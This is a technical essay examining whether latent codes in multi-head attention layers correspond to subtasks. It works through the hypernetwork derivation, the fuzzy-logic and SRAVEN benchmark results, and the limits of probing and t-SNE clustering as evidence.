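# Do latent codes in attention layers correspond to subtasks? Tests by clustering, probing and intervention

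## What a latent code in an attention layer is, and what it means for it to match a subtask

Most current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network built around attention layers. In an attention layer, each piece of the input collects information from other pieces. The layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For any two pieces, each head computes one number, which sets how much one piece contributes to the update of the other. Together, these numbers form a short vector. In *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that this vector selects the operation the layer applies to that pair, from a family of operations fixed by training. They called the vector a latent code. It is latent because it comes out of training, and nobody supplies or labels it.

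Transformers can sometimes solve a problem whose parts occurred in training even though the combination did not, an ability called compositional generalization. One possible explanation is that the network has an operation for each familiar part and selects it through its latent code. If so, the codes should correspond to the subtasks a person would name when describing the problem. It is also possible that the codes don't correspond to any subtasks a person would recognize.

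### Tokens, heads and attention scores

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words in a language model and may be single cells in a symbolic puzzle. It represents each token as a vector of D numbers, which every layer updates. The original transformer, built for translation, used D = 512 (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*).

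When a layer updates a token, called the query token and indexed by q, it can draw on a set of key tokens, indexed by k. In a model that generates text, the key tokens are the query token itself and the tokens before it, because a mask blocks later ones. Each head has learned matrices that turn the query token's vector into a shorter "query" vector and each key token's vector into a "key" vector of the same length. The head computes the dot product of the two by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, then divides it by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. The result is large when the two vectors match. In standard attention, the softmax function then converts the scaled dot products between one query and all its keys into positive weights that sum to one. The weight that head h gives to key k for query q is the attention score, a(h,q,k).

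Each head also has a learned value matrix, which extracts from each key token the information that the head will pass on. The head multiplies each extract by its key's score and adds up the results. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads, each with extracts of 64 numbers. They used several because a single head has to average over everything it attends to, while several heads can pick up different features from different positions. They also inspected the scores by eye and reported that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks".

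That remark concerns individual heads, whereas a latent code consists of the same scores for one pair of tokens across all the heads.

### From concatenated heads to a hypernetwork

Write x(k) for the vector of key token k, and W_value(h) for the value matrix of head h. What head h collects for the query token is

r(h) = Σ_k a(h,q,k) W_value(h) x(k)

where Σ_k means "add up over all keys". The usual description of the layer stacks the results r(1), …, r(H) of all H heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix, W_out. Stacked like this, the heads look as if they were entangled in the last step.

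They are not, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out. Cut W_out into H blocks of columns, so that block W_out(h) meets only the part of the long vector that came from head h. Multiplying the stacked vector by the whole matrix then gives the same result as multiplying each r(h) by its own block and adding:

output(q) = Σ_h W_out(h) r(h) = Σ_h W_out(h) Σ_k a(h,q,k) W_value(h) x(k)

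Only rearrangement remains. The score a(h,q,k) is a single number, so it can move to the front of the matrices. Both sums are finite, so their order can change. Summing over heads first and over keys second gives

output(q) = Σ_k ( Σ_h a(h,q,k) W_out(h) W_value(h) ) x(k)

The layer multiplies the key token's vector by the expression in the large brackets, which is a single D × D matrix. The *latent code* of the pair (q,k) is the list of scores a(1,q,k), …, a(H,q,k), one per head. The *head matrix* of head h is the product W_out(h) W_value(h), which determines what that head writes when it attends. The *operation* is the whole bracketed expression, the sum of the head matrices weighted by the latent code.

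A hypernetwork is a network that produces the weights of another network. Ha, Dai and Le introduced the term in *HyperNetworks* (2016). *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) describes the general form, in which a function g takes a conditioning input z and returns the weights g(z) of a second network f, which then processes the data. In attention, z is the latent code, g is the weighted sum of head matrices, and f, the value network, only multiplies a vector by the resulting matrix. Both networks are linear, but Schug and colleagues also built a variant, HYLA, whose value network is nonlinear.

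After training, the layer uses the same H head matrices for every pair of tokens in every input, and only the code in the bracket changes from pair to pair. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes that a layer in a convolutional network, the older standard for images, also has many learned filters but applies them with fixed coefficients, whereas attention weights adapt to the input.

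In Vaswani and colleagues' base model, each operation is a 512 × 512 matrix with 262,144 entries, but the code that selects it has only eight numbers. Every operation the layer can apply is a mixture of the same eight matrices. With a single head, the code is one number, and the layer can only scale one fixed matrix.

The derivation is an identity that holds for any multi-head attention layer, even one with random, untrained weights, so it cannot by itself be evidence that codes are meaningful. It also covers only the attention step, not the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers and can do much of the computation for a task. Elhage and colleagues also set aside biases and layer normalization (a rescaling of each token's vector before it enters the layer), which complicate the algebra without changing its form much.

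Schug and colleagues add a hypothesis about learning to the algebra. Because one set of head matrices has to serve all pairs, training should favour operations that are useful in many places, and the network should reuse the codes for those operations. In their conference slides, they conjecture that the mechanism "supports composing reusable operations". This could be false for a given network even though the derivation is correct.

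### An example with two heads

Suppose that each token has two features and the layer has two heads. Head 1 copies feature 1 into the first position of the output. Head 2 moves feature 2 into that same position. Neither writes anything else. The head matrices are then

head 1: first row (1, 0), second row (0, 0)

head 2: first row (0, 1), second row (0, 0)

and for a code (a₁, a₂) the operation has first row (a₁, a₂) and a second row of zeros. Applied to a key token, it writes a₁ × feature 1 + a₂ × feature 2.

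Suppose the key token is (3, 2). The code (1, 0) gives 3, so the layer copies the first feature. The code (1, 1) gives 3 + 2 = 5, so the layer adds. The code (1, −1) gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the layer subtracts. Addition and subtraction arise only from combining the two heads. Anyone who examined each head separately would find one that copies and one that moves.

The size of a code matters as well as the proportions between its numbers. The code (0.1, 0.1) also selects addition, but at a tenth of the strength, and (0, 0) makes the layer ignore the token. The same numbers therefore determine both whether the layer uses a token and what it does with it. *Compositional Attention* (2021) describes this coupling within a single head, as a rigid link between search (finding the relevant token) and retrieval (reading something from it), and proposes an architecture that separates the two. In a standard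 layer, two codes can differ a lot in length but stand for the same treatment of a token, so a large distance between codes doesn't always mean that the treatment differs.

The code (1, −1) requires a negative score, which only some types of attention can produce. Linear attention uses the scaled dot products without a softmax. A dot product is negative when the query and key vectors point in roughly opposite directions, so negative scores are common in linear attention. Softmax attention takes the exponential of each dot product and divides by the total. Exponentials are always positive, so the scores are too, and a softmax layer with these two heads cannot subtract.

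A token's code can still get very close to (1, 1), because for each query, each head independently distributes a total weight of one among the key tokens. If both heads put nearly all their weight on the same token, that token's code is nearly (1, 1) and every other token's code is nearly (0, 0).

Normalizing over keys also makes a pair's code in softmax attention depend on which other keys are present. Suppose a new token enters the sequence and gets the same score in head 2 as the old one. Head 2 now splits its weight between them, so the old pair's code drops from about (1, 1) to about (1, 0.5), and the layer writes about 4 instead of 5 for the old token, even though neither member of the pair has changed. In plain linear attention, the vectors of the two tokens completely determine the pair's code.

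A softmax layer can still subtract if training puts the minus sign in a head matrix. If a third head writes *minus* feature 2, the code (1, 0, 1) gives 3 − 2 = 1 without a negative score. Trained networks seem to learn such arrangements. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) analyses small softmax models that learn to fit a line to examples in their input, and with two heads the solution always has one positive and one negative head. Subtraction may therefore appear as (1, −1) in one network and as (1, 0, 1) in another, so a code can't be interpreted without knowing the head matrices its numbers multiply.

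### Other things that go by similar names

Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, uses "latent" or "task" in the names of several other objects. Evidence about these objects does not apply to the codes defined above.

A head's output is easily confused with its score, more so than the other quantities. The score is one number per key, while the output is a vector that sums the information read from all the tokens. In the example, if head 2 writes a 2, that could come from a score of 1 on a feature of 2 or a score of 0.5 on a feature of 4. Todd and colleagues used head outputs in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They averaged each head's output over many prompts that demonstrate a task through worked examples. They then ran the model on prompts with scrambled answers, replaced one head's output at a time with its average, and measured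 how far the model recovered the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effect. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) repeats the selection over 37 natural-language tasks and describes the vectors as ones that can be added back into the model to reproduce the task. This is strong causal evidence about what certain heads write, in several layers at once, but it does not involve the attention scores of a single pair.

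Task vectors, which Hendel and colleagues described in the same year, summarize what the examples in a prompt demonstrate. They are in the hidden state, the full vector of D numbers that passes from one layer to the next. A latent code differs from a task vector in size and location, but it may well depend on one, since the network computes queries and keys from the hidden state.

Sparse-autoencoder features come from a second network, which researchers train afterwards to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, or "latent". Transcoders, a closely related method, learn substitutes for the network's own functions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that these substitutes are hard to relate to the parameters that do the computing, because they have a different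 form from the original functions. Latent codes in attention avoid this problem because researchers read them directly off the layer, but nothing in their construction encourages them to be interpretable.

In multi-head latent attention, which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes, "latent" instead refers to a compressed vector from which the layer reconstructs the keys and values of all heads. In the older reading of linear attention as a "fast weight programmer", the layer also builds a matrix on the fly, but Schug and colleagues note that it sums over keys. The hypernetwork reading sums over heads and gets a separate matrix for every query-key pair.

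The concept closest to a latent code is the model-wide attention vector, introduced in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019). For a pair of words in a sentence, this vector collects the pair's scores from every head in every layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. It contains the same kind of scores as a latent code, but joined across all the layers, and Coenen, Reif and colleagues made no claim about operations based on it.

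### Operations and subtasks

A subtask is a component of a task that recurs in other tasks. For example, a rule of a puzzle is a subtask if other puzzles combine it with different rules, and a term of a logical formula is a subtask if it appears in other formulas. This definition depends on how people describe tasks, whereas an operation is a matrix, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that operations correspond to subtasks.

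In the example, the same code can serve different subtasks. If the code stays at (1, 1) but an earlier layer flips the sign of the second feature, the key token becomes (3, −2) and the output is 1. The network as a whole has subtracted 2 from 3, although this layer still performed addition. Different codes can also produce the same operation when head matrices overlap. The way people divide a task into subtasks is somewhat arbitrary, too. In the puzzle that Schug and colleagues designed, increasing a number by one and increasing it by two count as two rules, but a network might reasonably treat them as one.

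Two findings give some reason to look at all heads jointly rather than look for one head per subtask. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) tested whether the activity that drives a classification in twelve-head vision transformers is concentrated in a few heads. The real heads were only slightly more specialized than random groupings of the same dimensions, and the difference was well within the variation across the data. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a small language model into simple parts, each of which matters on only some inputs, and found that the parts in attention layers typically span several heads.

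These findings fit a code that spreads over heads, but a part that spans several heads may use only a portion of each, and a latent code has only one number for each whole head. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* raises a more direct concern. It studied transformers trained on artificial sequences for which the correct computation is known in advance, and found that the task constrained only the heads' total contribution. How the network divided that total varied with the number of heads and the course of training, and some heads served several independent computations at once. If the division is that free, a network can perform a subtask perfectly and still have codes in which the subtask is unrecognizable.

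### Four claims

"The latent codes correspond to subtasks" can mean at least four things.

1. The codes form groups. Codes from many inputs fall into clusters instead of spreading out evenly.
2. The codes match named subtasks. Either the clusters line up with the subtasks, or a probe, a simple classifier trained on the codes, can predict which subtask an input calls for.
3. The match holds on held-out combinations, that is, on sets of subtasks that never occurred together in training.
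4. Changing the code changes the subtask performed. If one replaces the code for addition with the code for subtraction inside a working network, the network subtracts.

Each claim asserts more than the one before, but the second does not strictly imply the first, because a probe can succeed on codes that shade into one another without visible clusters. Clusters may also follow something other than the subtask, such as the size of the correct answer or the position of a token, so testing the second claim requires labels, which are not needed for the first. The third claim is needed because a probe may have learned only which codes go with familiar combinations of rules. If the network handles a rule the same way in new combinations, a probe trained on the old ones should still recognize it.

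Coenen and colleagues' work on BERT illustrates the second claim on its own. They trained linear probes on the attention vectors of word pairs. One probe predicted whether a grammatical dependency linked the two words, and it was right 85.8% of the time on a test with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Another predicted which of 30 types the dependency was, with 71.9% accuracy. They reasonably concluded that the attention vectors encode syntactic information. However, they did not alter the vectors to see whether BERT's behaviour changed, so their result doesn't show whether BERT uses that information in the form the probes detected.

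The first three claims can all be true while the fourth is false. In the two-head example, suppose an earlier layer has already identified the operation as addition or subtraction, computed the answer, and stored it in feature 1. The present layer only has to copy feature 1, so head 1 always has a score of 1. Head 2 happens to respond to the operation label left in the hidden state, with a score of 1 for addition and 0 for subtraction. Suppose also that head 2's output has no effect, because its head matrix is zero or because later layers ignore that part of the vector. The codes are then (1, 1) for every addition and (1, 0) for every subtraction. They form two perfect clusters and match the subtasks without error, including for new combinations as long as the earlier layer handles those correctly. But the codes only reflect the operation identified in the earlier layer, and swapping one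 for the other does not change the answer.

Schug and colleagues' evidence reaches the third claim. They plotted codes from networks trained on two reasoning tasks and saw clusters that followed the subtasks. They also trained a classifier on codes from the training tasks, and it predicted the subtasks in held-out combinations. In its abstract, *Attention as a Hypernetwork* takes this predictive success to reveal that codes acquired in training "are reused to solve unseen problem instances". But the classifier result doesn't establish that the codes have this causal role, because the trace in the example above would pass the same test. The slides call HYLA an "experimental intervention", but the paper's interventions change the architecture and then train a new network. They bear on whether the mechanism helps networks generalize, not on what a particular code does in a network that is already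 trained.

Testing the fourth claim requires editing codes directly and checking for a specific new answer, because almost any large change to a layer's internal values will spoil the original one. For example, if the input (3, 2) originally gives 5, it should give 1 once the subtraction code is put in place.

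## Tasks built so that the subtasks are known

Ordinary text doesn't come with the subtask labels that tests of the last three claims require. To predict the next word of a sentence, a language model may need grammar, a fact learned in training and a name from earlier in the text, and there is no agreed list of such subtasks. Determining which combinations of them never occurred in a model's training data is even harder. Coenen and colleagues had grammatical labels for their word pairs, but no control over what BERT was trained on.

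Schug and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two artificial tasks. A program builds every example from a short list of components, so the researchers know which components each example contains and can exclude chosen combinations from training.

### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic lets truth values be any number from 0 to 1. AND takes the minimum of its inputs, OR takes the maximum, and NOT x is 1 − x. When all inputs are 0 or 1, these definitions match ordinary logic.

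Each function in the task joins terms with OR. A term joins all the variables with AND, and each variable appears either as it is or negated. With four variables there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible terms. If a function consists of two different terms, there are 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 functions. The terms are the subtasks, since each one recurs in 15 functions. One of the 120 is

(x₁ AND x₂ AND NOT x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND x₃ AND NOT x₄)

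For the input (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4), the first term is min(0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) = 0.2 and the second is min(0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6) = 0.6. The function returns the larger value, 0.6. For the input (0.8, 0.7, 0.1, 0.6), the first term is 0.6 and the second is 0.1, so the function again returns 0.6, but this time from the first term. Pairs like this let an experimenter check whether a code depends on which term produced the answer or only on the size of the answer.

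The network receives a sequence of worked examples without the formula. Each example is one token containing four input values and the function's output. The last token contains only the inputs, and the network has to predict the missing output by inferring from the examples which function produced them, an ability known as in-context learning. The sequences were 16, 32, 64 or 96 tokens long. The networks had two layers with eight heads each, so a latent code in this task has eight numbers.

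Schug and colleagues held out 30%, 50% or 70% of the functions from training, but every term in a held-out function appeared in at least one training function. At 70%, 36 of the 120 functions remained for training, and each term appeared in four or five of them on average.

### SRAVEN

Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test made of 3 × 3 grids of figures. The figures change across each row according to hidden rules, and the person must find the figure for the empty last panel. SRAVEN replaces the figures with numbers. Each panel has four features with values from 0 to 7, and each feature follows a single rule in all three rows. The network receives the eight complete panels and predicts the four numbers of the ninth.

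There are eight rules. Arithmetic is modulo 8, which means that counting starts again at 0 after 7.

| Rule | What happens along a row | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The number stays the same | 4, 4, 4 |
| Progression +1 | It rises by 1 at each step | 6, 7, 0 |
| Progression +2 | It rises by 2 | 5, 7, 1 |
| Progression −1 | It falls by 1 | 1, 0, 7 |
| Progression −2 | It falls by 2 | 3, 1, 7 |
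| Addition | The third number is the first plus the second | 5, 6, 3 |
| Subtraction | The third is the first minus the second | 2, 5, 5 |
| Distribute three | The same three numbers appear in every row, in a new order | 2, 7, 4 |

In the addition row, 5 + 6 = 11, and subtracting 8 gives 3. In their slides, Schug and colleagues describe each rule as a function that takes two integers and returns a third. This description fits seven of the eight rules. The exception is distribute three, where the last number in the final row depends on the first two and also on which three numbers appeared in the rows above.

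The original test offers several candidate answers, but in SRAVEN the network has to produce all four numbers itself. Schug and colleagues point out that this avoids a weakness of an earlier Raven-based benchmark, whose method for generating wrong candidates may have allowed shortcuts to the right answer.

If the features always appeared in the same order, a SRAVEN puzzle would be four separate small puzzles printed side by side. To prevent this, the program shuffles the order of the features in each column and keeps that column's order the same in all three rows. A version with two features shows the effect:

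| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (5, 2) | (2, 6) | (3, 2) |
| Row 2 | (1, 7) | (7, 4) | (5, 7) |
| Row 3 | (7, 4) | (4, 2) | ? |

The first entries in the first row are 5, 2, 3, which looks like subtraction. In the second row they are 1, 7, 5, which doesn't fit subtraction because 1 − 7 is 2 modulo 8. Swapping the two entries in each panel of the middle column solves this. One feature then runs 5, 6, 3 and 1, 4, 5, which is addition, and the other runs 2, 2, 2 and 7, 7, 7, which is constant. In the last row, 7 + 2 is 1 modulo 8 and the 4 stays the same, so the missing panel is (1, 4).

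Four features can be ordered in 24 ways in each column, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 ways to align the second and third columns with the first. The network has to find the alignment and the rules together, because it can't identify either without the other. Schug and colleagues took this difficulty from a 1990 study of the human test by the psychologists Carpenter, Just and Shell. In one of that study's puzzles, a person may first look for separate rules for the curved shapes, lines and rectangles, when the answer depends on grouping the figures by whether they are horizontal or vertical.

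Shuffling also means that a second set of rules and alignments can fit all eight panels but give a different ninth panel. Checking every puzzle would take too long, so Schug and colleagues tested a random sample of 4,096 and estimated that 0.32% are ambiguous. With only four possible values per feature, the figure would be 6.4%. They left the ambiguous puzzles in, but so few can hardly affect the results.

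A combination in SRAVEN is a choice of four rules from the eight. The same rule may govern several features, and order doesn't matter. For R rules and K features, the paper gives the number of combinations as the binomial coefficient (R + K − 1 choose K), which here is (11 choose 4) = 330. Most experiments reserved 25% of these for testing, which left about 247 for training. Because order doesn't matter, no test combination is a reordering of a training combination.

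### Do the networks solve held-out combinations?

Latent codes are informative about reuse only if the network can solve new combinations of subtasks. If it can't, codes that match the subtasks show at most that the network recognized them.

R² measures performance on the fuzzy-logic task as the share of the variation in the correct answers that the predictions account for. A perfect network scores 1, and one that always predicts the average answer scores 0. With 70% of the functions (84 of 120) held out and sequences of 32 tokens, a standard softmax transformer scored 0.63 on the held-out functions. Some of what it learned from the other 36 functions therefore transferred, though its predictions were far from exact.

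SRAVEN is stricter, because a puzzle counts as solved only if all four numbers are right. Random guessing would succeed once in 4,096 attempts. Schug and colleagues varied the number of training puzzles and the networks' width and depth (4 to 16 layers). They report that every type of attention they tried solved 80% of the puzzles with held-out combinations when given enough data and a large enough network, and that HYLA was ahead at the smaller sizes. Smaller networks do considerably worse, and a standard four-layer transformer solved 56.6% after 20 million training puzzles.

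Chen, Yu and colleagues independently obtained a similar figure in *In-Context Compositional Learning via Sparse Coding Transformer* (2025). They reran SRAVEN with the same 25% held out, and their standard four-layer transformer solved 58.1% of the new puzzles after training on 40 million. Their own variant, which sets small attention scores to exactly zero and carries scores over from the complete rows to the incomplete one, reached 82.7% with eight layers. Schug and colleagues took some of their plots of latent codes from four-layer networks that were also trained on 40 million puzzles. If the standard networks among them performed like the one in the rerun, they failed on about four in ten of the new puzzles.

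However, a network that fails a puzzle may still get some of its subtasks right. If it solves 58.1% of puzzles, the share of single features it gets right could be as low as 58%, if failed puzzles are wrong in all four features, or as high as about 90%, if they are wrong in just one. *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2025) reports a large gap of this kind, with 96.88% of the predicted tokens correct but only 45.31% of the final answers. Accuracy per feature is more relevant to a question about subtasks, and the 80% on SRAVEN probably understates how often the networks carry out the individual rules correctly.

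### How much of the task space training has to cover

The share of combinations held out matters as much as the accuracy. When 25% are held out at random, every test combination still has many similar combinations in the training set. A combination of four different rules has 28 neighbours that differ from it in a single rule, and on average 21 of these would be in the training set. High accuracy on this split therefore shows that a network generalizes only to combinations close to those it was trained on.

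Schug and colleagues also varied the share of combinations held out on SRAVEN from 10% to 90%. The accuracies they plot lie roughly between 50% and 90%. With 90% held out, the networks train on just 33 of the 330 combinations, although each rule still appears 16 or 17 times among them on average. The networks can therefore succeed on new combinations without having seen nearly all the others, which makes it more plausible that they learn something about individual rules.

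Two later studies looked at what drives this kind of generalization. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found that more data and larger models are enough, across several ways of encoding the task, as long as the training tasks sufficiently cover the space of possible tasks. Two of the three researchers also worked on the hypernetwork paper, so this result is less independent than Chen and colleagues' rerun. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) ran controlled experiments on vision models and attributed compositional generalization to the diversity of the data, including how many combinations it covers, rather than to its amount.

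The two results are compatible, since the first is conditional on coverage. Together they suggest caution about the phrase "at sufficient scale", because adding twenty million puzzles built from the same few combinations may not achieve what adding a handful of new combinations would.

### Failure on unseen terms

Schug and colleagues also tested the fuzzy-logic networks on functions containing terms that never appeared in training. All the networks failed, regardless of attention type, sequence length or the share held out of training. They describe this as expected and discuss it only briefly, but the result is quite informative.

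The networks' failure on unseen terms suggests that they rely on something they learned about particular terms in training, as the idea of reusable operations predicts. A network could in principle predict the missing output without using terms, by averaging the outputs of worked examples whose inputs are close to the new input. But that method would work about equally well on held-out combinations and unseen terms, so the failure is evidence against it.

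However, each term is itself a combination of four variables, plain or negated, joined by AND. Training on most of the terms covers every variable in both forms, so an unseen term is a new combination of familiar parts. If one treats the plain and negated variables as the subtasks, the same experiment shows a failure of compositional generalization. Whether the networks generalize compositionally therefore depends on which components the experimenters count as subtasks.

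It is also unclear whether the networks are unable to compute the new term. They have to infer the function from examples, and training never required them to infer one outside the familiar set, so they may settle on the nearest familiar function.

*A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* found a similar pattern with Raven puzzles. Its transformer was nearly perfect on the rules it had trained on but did much worse when the researchers left rules out of training. This limit may be specific to standard architectures. Chen and colleagues trained one-layer networks on panels with one spatial layout and tested them on another. The standard network produced blurred averages, while their variant, which is built to transfer from the complete rows to the incomplete one, predicted the right panel.

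### The rule behind the data and the procedure in the network

In both tasks, each example's label records how the program generated that example. The network receives only the numbers and can reach the right answer by any method.

A network could handle SRAVEN's eight rules with only four procedures. In a row governed by constant or by any of the four progressions, the third number equals twice the second minus the first, modulo 8. For the row 6, 7, 0, that is 14 − 6 = 8, which is 0 modulo 8. For 3, 1, 7, it is 2 − 3 = −1, which is 7. Once a network has lined up the columns, it can use this one formula for all five rules, in both familiar and held-out combinations, without distinguishing between them. It would need three more procedures, for addition, subtraction and distribute three. Its codes might then form four groups, and anyone who expected eight would wrongly conclude that the network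 had failed to find subtasks, when it had divided the task sensibly.

The low rate of ambiguous puzzles doesn't exclude this, because Schug and colleagues counted a puzzle as ambiguous only if another set of rules led to a different answer. Their estimate of 0.3% doesn't measure how often there are other ways of reaching the same answer.

Fuzzy logic also allows more than one way to compute the answer. Minimum and maximum always return one of the values they receive, so the output for any input is either one variable or one minus that variable. In the two examples above, the answer 0.6 was 1 − x₄ for the first input and x₄ for the second. A network could represent both terms and compare them, or it could identify the variable that decides the answer and either copy it or subtract it from one. With the second method, its codes might correspond more closely to that variable than to the terms.

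Networks can compute the same rule by different procedures. SRAVEN's addition rule is modular addition, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied with a modulus of 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Their networks place the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Some networks then add the two angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points. Others find the midpoint of the two points and determine which slice of the circle it falls in, which needs no multiplication. The second method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint lies near the centre, where all the slices meet. This weakness shows in the outputs of one network, where, after Zhong and colleagues had isolated a single circle, the midpoint formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the angle-addition formula for about 75%. Small changes to a network's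 settings and initial weights were enough to change which method it learned from the same data.

These count as one procedure or two depending on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network implement the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, in different ways. In this account, each group of neurons responds to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates for the sum, and the groups together identify the answer.

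Latent codes are part of how a network implements a task, though, and a network may implement the task without using them. In Zhong and colleagues' main comparison, the network that used the midpoint method had constant attention, meaning that its attention scores were the same for every input. Its latent codes therefore could not contain any information about the numbers it was adding, but it still learned modular addition.

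## Evidence from clustering the codes without labels

Clustering is the most direct way to test the first of the four claims, that codes form groups. It needs labels only after the groups have been found, to work out what their members have in common. Schug and colleagues did both steps by eye. They plotted codes from their trained networks as points and looked for clusters, then coloured the points by term, rule or the size of a number to see which colouring matched the clusters.

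### Which codes they plotted

A layer has one code for every pair of tokens, so plotting the codes requires choosing a pair. Schug and colleagues paired the last token of the sequence, from which the network reads out its answer, with itself. Each example then has one code per layer, a vector of eight scores in fuzzy logic and 16 in SRAVEN. A SRAVEN puzzle has four rules, but the network predicts only one number from the last token, so each code gets one rule as its label.

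This choice leaves out most of what the layer does. The layer applies 32 operations, one per key, to update the last token in a sequence of 32. The plotted code selects only the operation applied to that token's own content.

In softmax attention, the plotted scores also depend on how much weight each head puts on other tokens, because a head's weights sum to one. If a head puts 0.7 on a panel in an earlier row, its entry in the code can't exceed 0.3. The codes for distribute three, which needs numbers from earlier rows, might therefore form a separate cluster just because some heads put their weight on those rows. In linear attention and HYLA, the score for one token doesn't limit the scores for others, and Schug and colleagues found clusters in those networks too.

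### The clusters in the two tasks

The fuzzy-logic codes came from functions held out of training. In the second and final layer, the codes formed clearly separate clusters for all three types of attention. The clusters partly matched the correct output value, but they matched the function behind each example much more closely. The plot in the main text colours the codes by the function's first term, and plots in an appendix colour them by the second term and by the whole function.

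Schug and colleagues saw only moderate structure in the first layer. This is expected for linear attention and HYLA, where the code depends only on the token's own vector. In the first layer, that vector contains four input values and no information about the function, so any first-layer clusters in these networks must reflect the inputs.

In SRAVEN, the clusters in the final layer closely matched the rule, again for all types of attention. In earlier layers, the size of the numbers explained more of the clustering. Under each of the eight rules, the answer is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 7. Clustering by answer alone would therefore mix the rules evenly, so the rule clusters can't be a by-product of the answer's size.

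The paper is inconsistent about which numbers the early-layer codes follow. The main text says they are the inputs that the last token needs to attend to, while the captions refer to the predicted value. If the codes follow the inputs, the early layers are probably still reading the row. If they follow the predicted value, the network may have computed the answer before the final layer, in which case the rule clusters in that layer would appear too late to have selected the operation that produced it.

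### What t-SNE keeps and what it distorts

To put vectors of eight or 16 numbers on a page, Schug and colleagues used t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding, which van der Maaten and Hinton published in 2008. For each point i, the method gives every other point j a weight that shrinks with the distance d(i,j) between them:

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σ_i²)

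The weights around each point sum to one. The user sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and the method adjusts the width σ_i for each point until its weights match that setting. It then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and rescales the results so that the weights of all pairs sum to one. The method computes a second set of weights from the distances on the page, using a curve that falls off more slowly. It then moves the points step by step to bring the second set closer to the first, though the final layout may not be the best possible one.

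A t-SNE plot usually shows distinct groups if the data contain them. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* that t-SNE visibly separates clusters that are far enough apart in the original data.

Drawing conclusions about the data from the plot is riskier. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed that adding the same constant C to all the squared distances does not change the plot. In the formula above, this multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C / 2σ_i²), so the factor cancels.

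A small calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that two points in the same cluster are always at distance 1 and two points in different clusters at distance 3. A common measure of separation is the silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1, and here it is (3 − 1) / 3, or about 0.67. Now add 100 to all the squared distances. They go from 1 and 9 to 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44 and the score drops to 0.04. There is almost no separation left, but t-SNE produces the same plot.

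Bergam and colleagues did the same with real data. For measurements of 2,638 single cells, they built an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters but an essentially identical t-SNE plot. They also changed the distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1%, and t-SNE produced very different plots depending on which changes they chose.

These constructions need many dimensions, though. Bergam and colleagues work with n points in n − 1 dimensions, where all the points can be nearly equidistant. At most nine points can be exactly equidistant in eight dimensions, and at most 17 in 16 dimensions. Hundreds of latent codes can't all be close to equidistant in so few dimensions, so the most extreme illusion is not a risk here.

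t-SNE ignores the overall scale of the distances, in any number of dimensions. If every distance shrinks by a factor of 1,000, so does σ_i, the bandwidth t-SNE fits to each point, and the plot stays the same. Suppose the codes for one rule lie around (0.500, 0.500) and those for another around (0.501, 0.500), with a spread of 0.0001 within each group. The plot would show two clean clusters, although the layer does practically the same thing for both rules. Schug and colleagues also print a sample of raw SRAVEN scores and the average scores for each rule, which provides a partial check.

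The size of a plotted cluster isn't informative either, because σ_i adapts to the local density, so a tight group can look as large as a loose one. Distances between clusters are also uninformative, because points far apart have weights near zero and the original data barely constrain where the clusters go. The perplexity affects all of this, but the paper doesn't include it in its list of hyperparameters.

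Outliers tend to disappear in t-SNE plots. Bergam and colleagues took a random subset of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. Principal component analysis, an older method that projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most, kept most of the fraudulent transactions apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. In SRAVEN, unusual codes may belong to puzzles that the network gets wrong. The colours in the plot mark the rule that the correct answer requires, which is not necessarily the rule the network applied. Separate plots for solved and failed puzzles would help, especially for four-layer networks, which may fail on about four in ten.

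Still, t-SNE can't have produced the match between clusters and colours, because it never uses the labels. Bergam and colleagues' impostor datasets also kept the order of each point's neighbours, which is the main information t-SNE uses. When most points of one colour lie together, it is reasonable to conclude that nearby codes usually belong to the same rule. It remains unclear how far apart the rules are and whether the differences are large enough to affect the layer.

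### One set of examples per function

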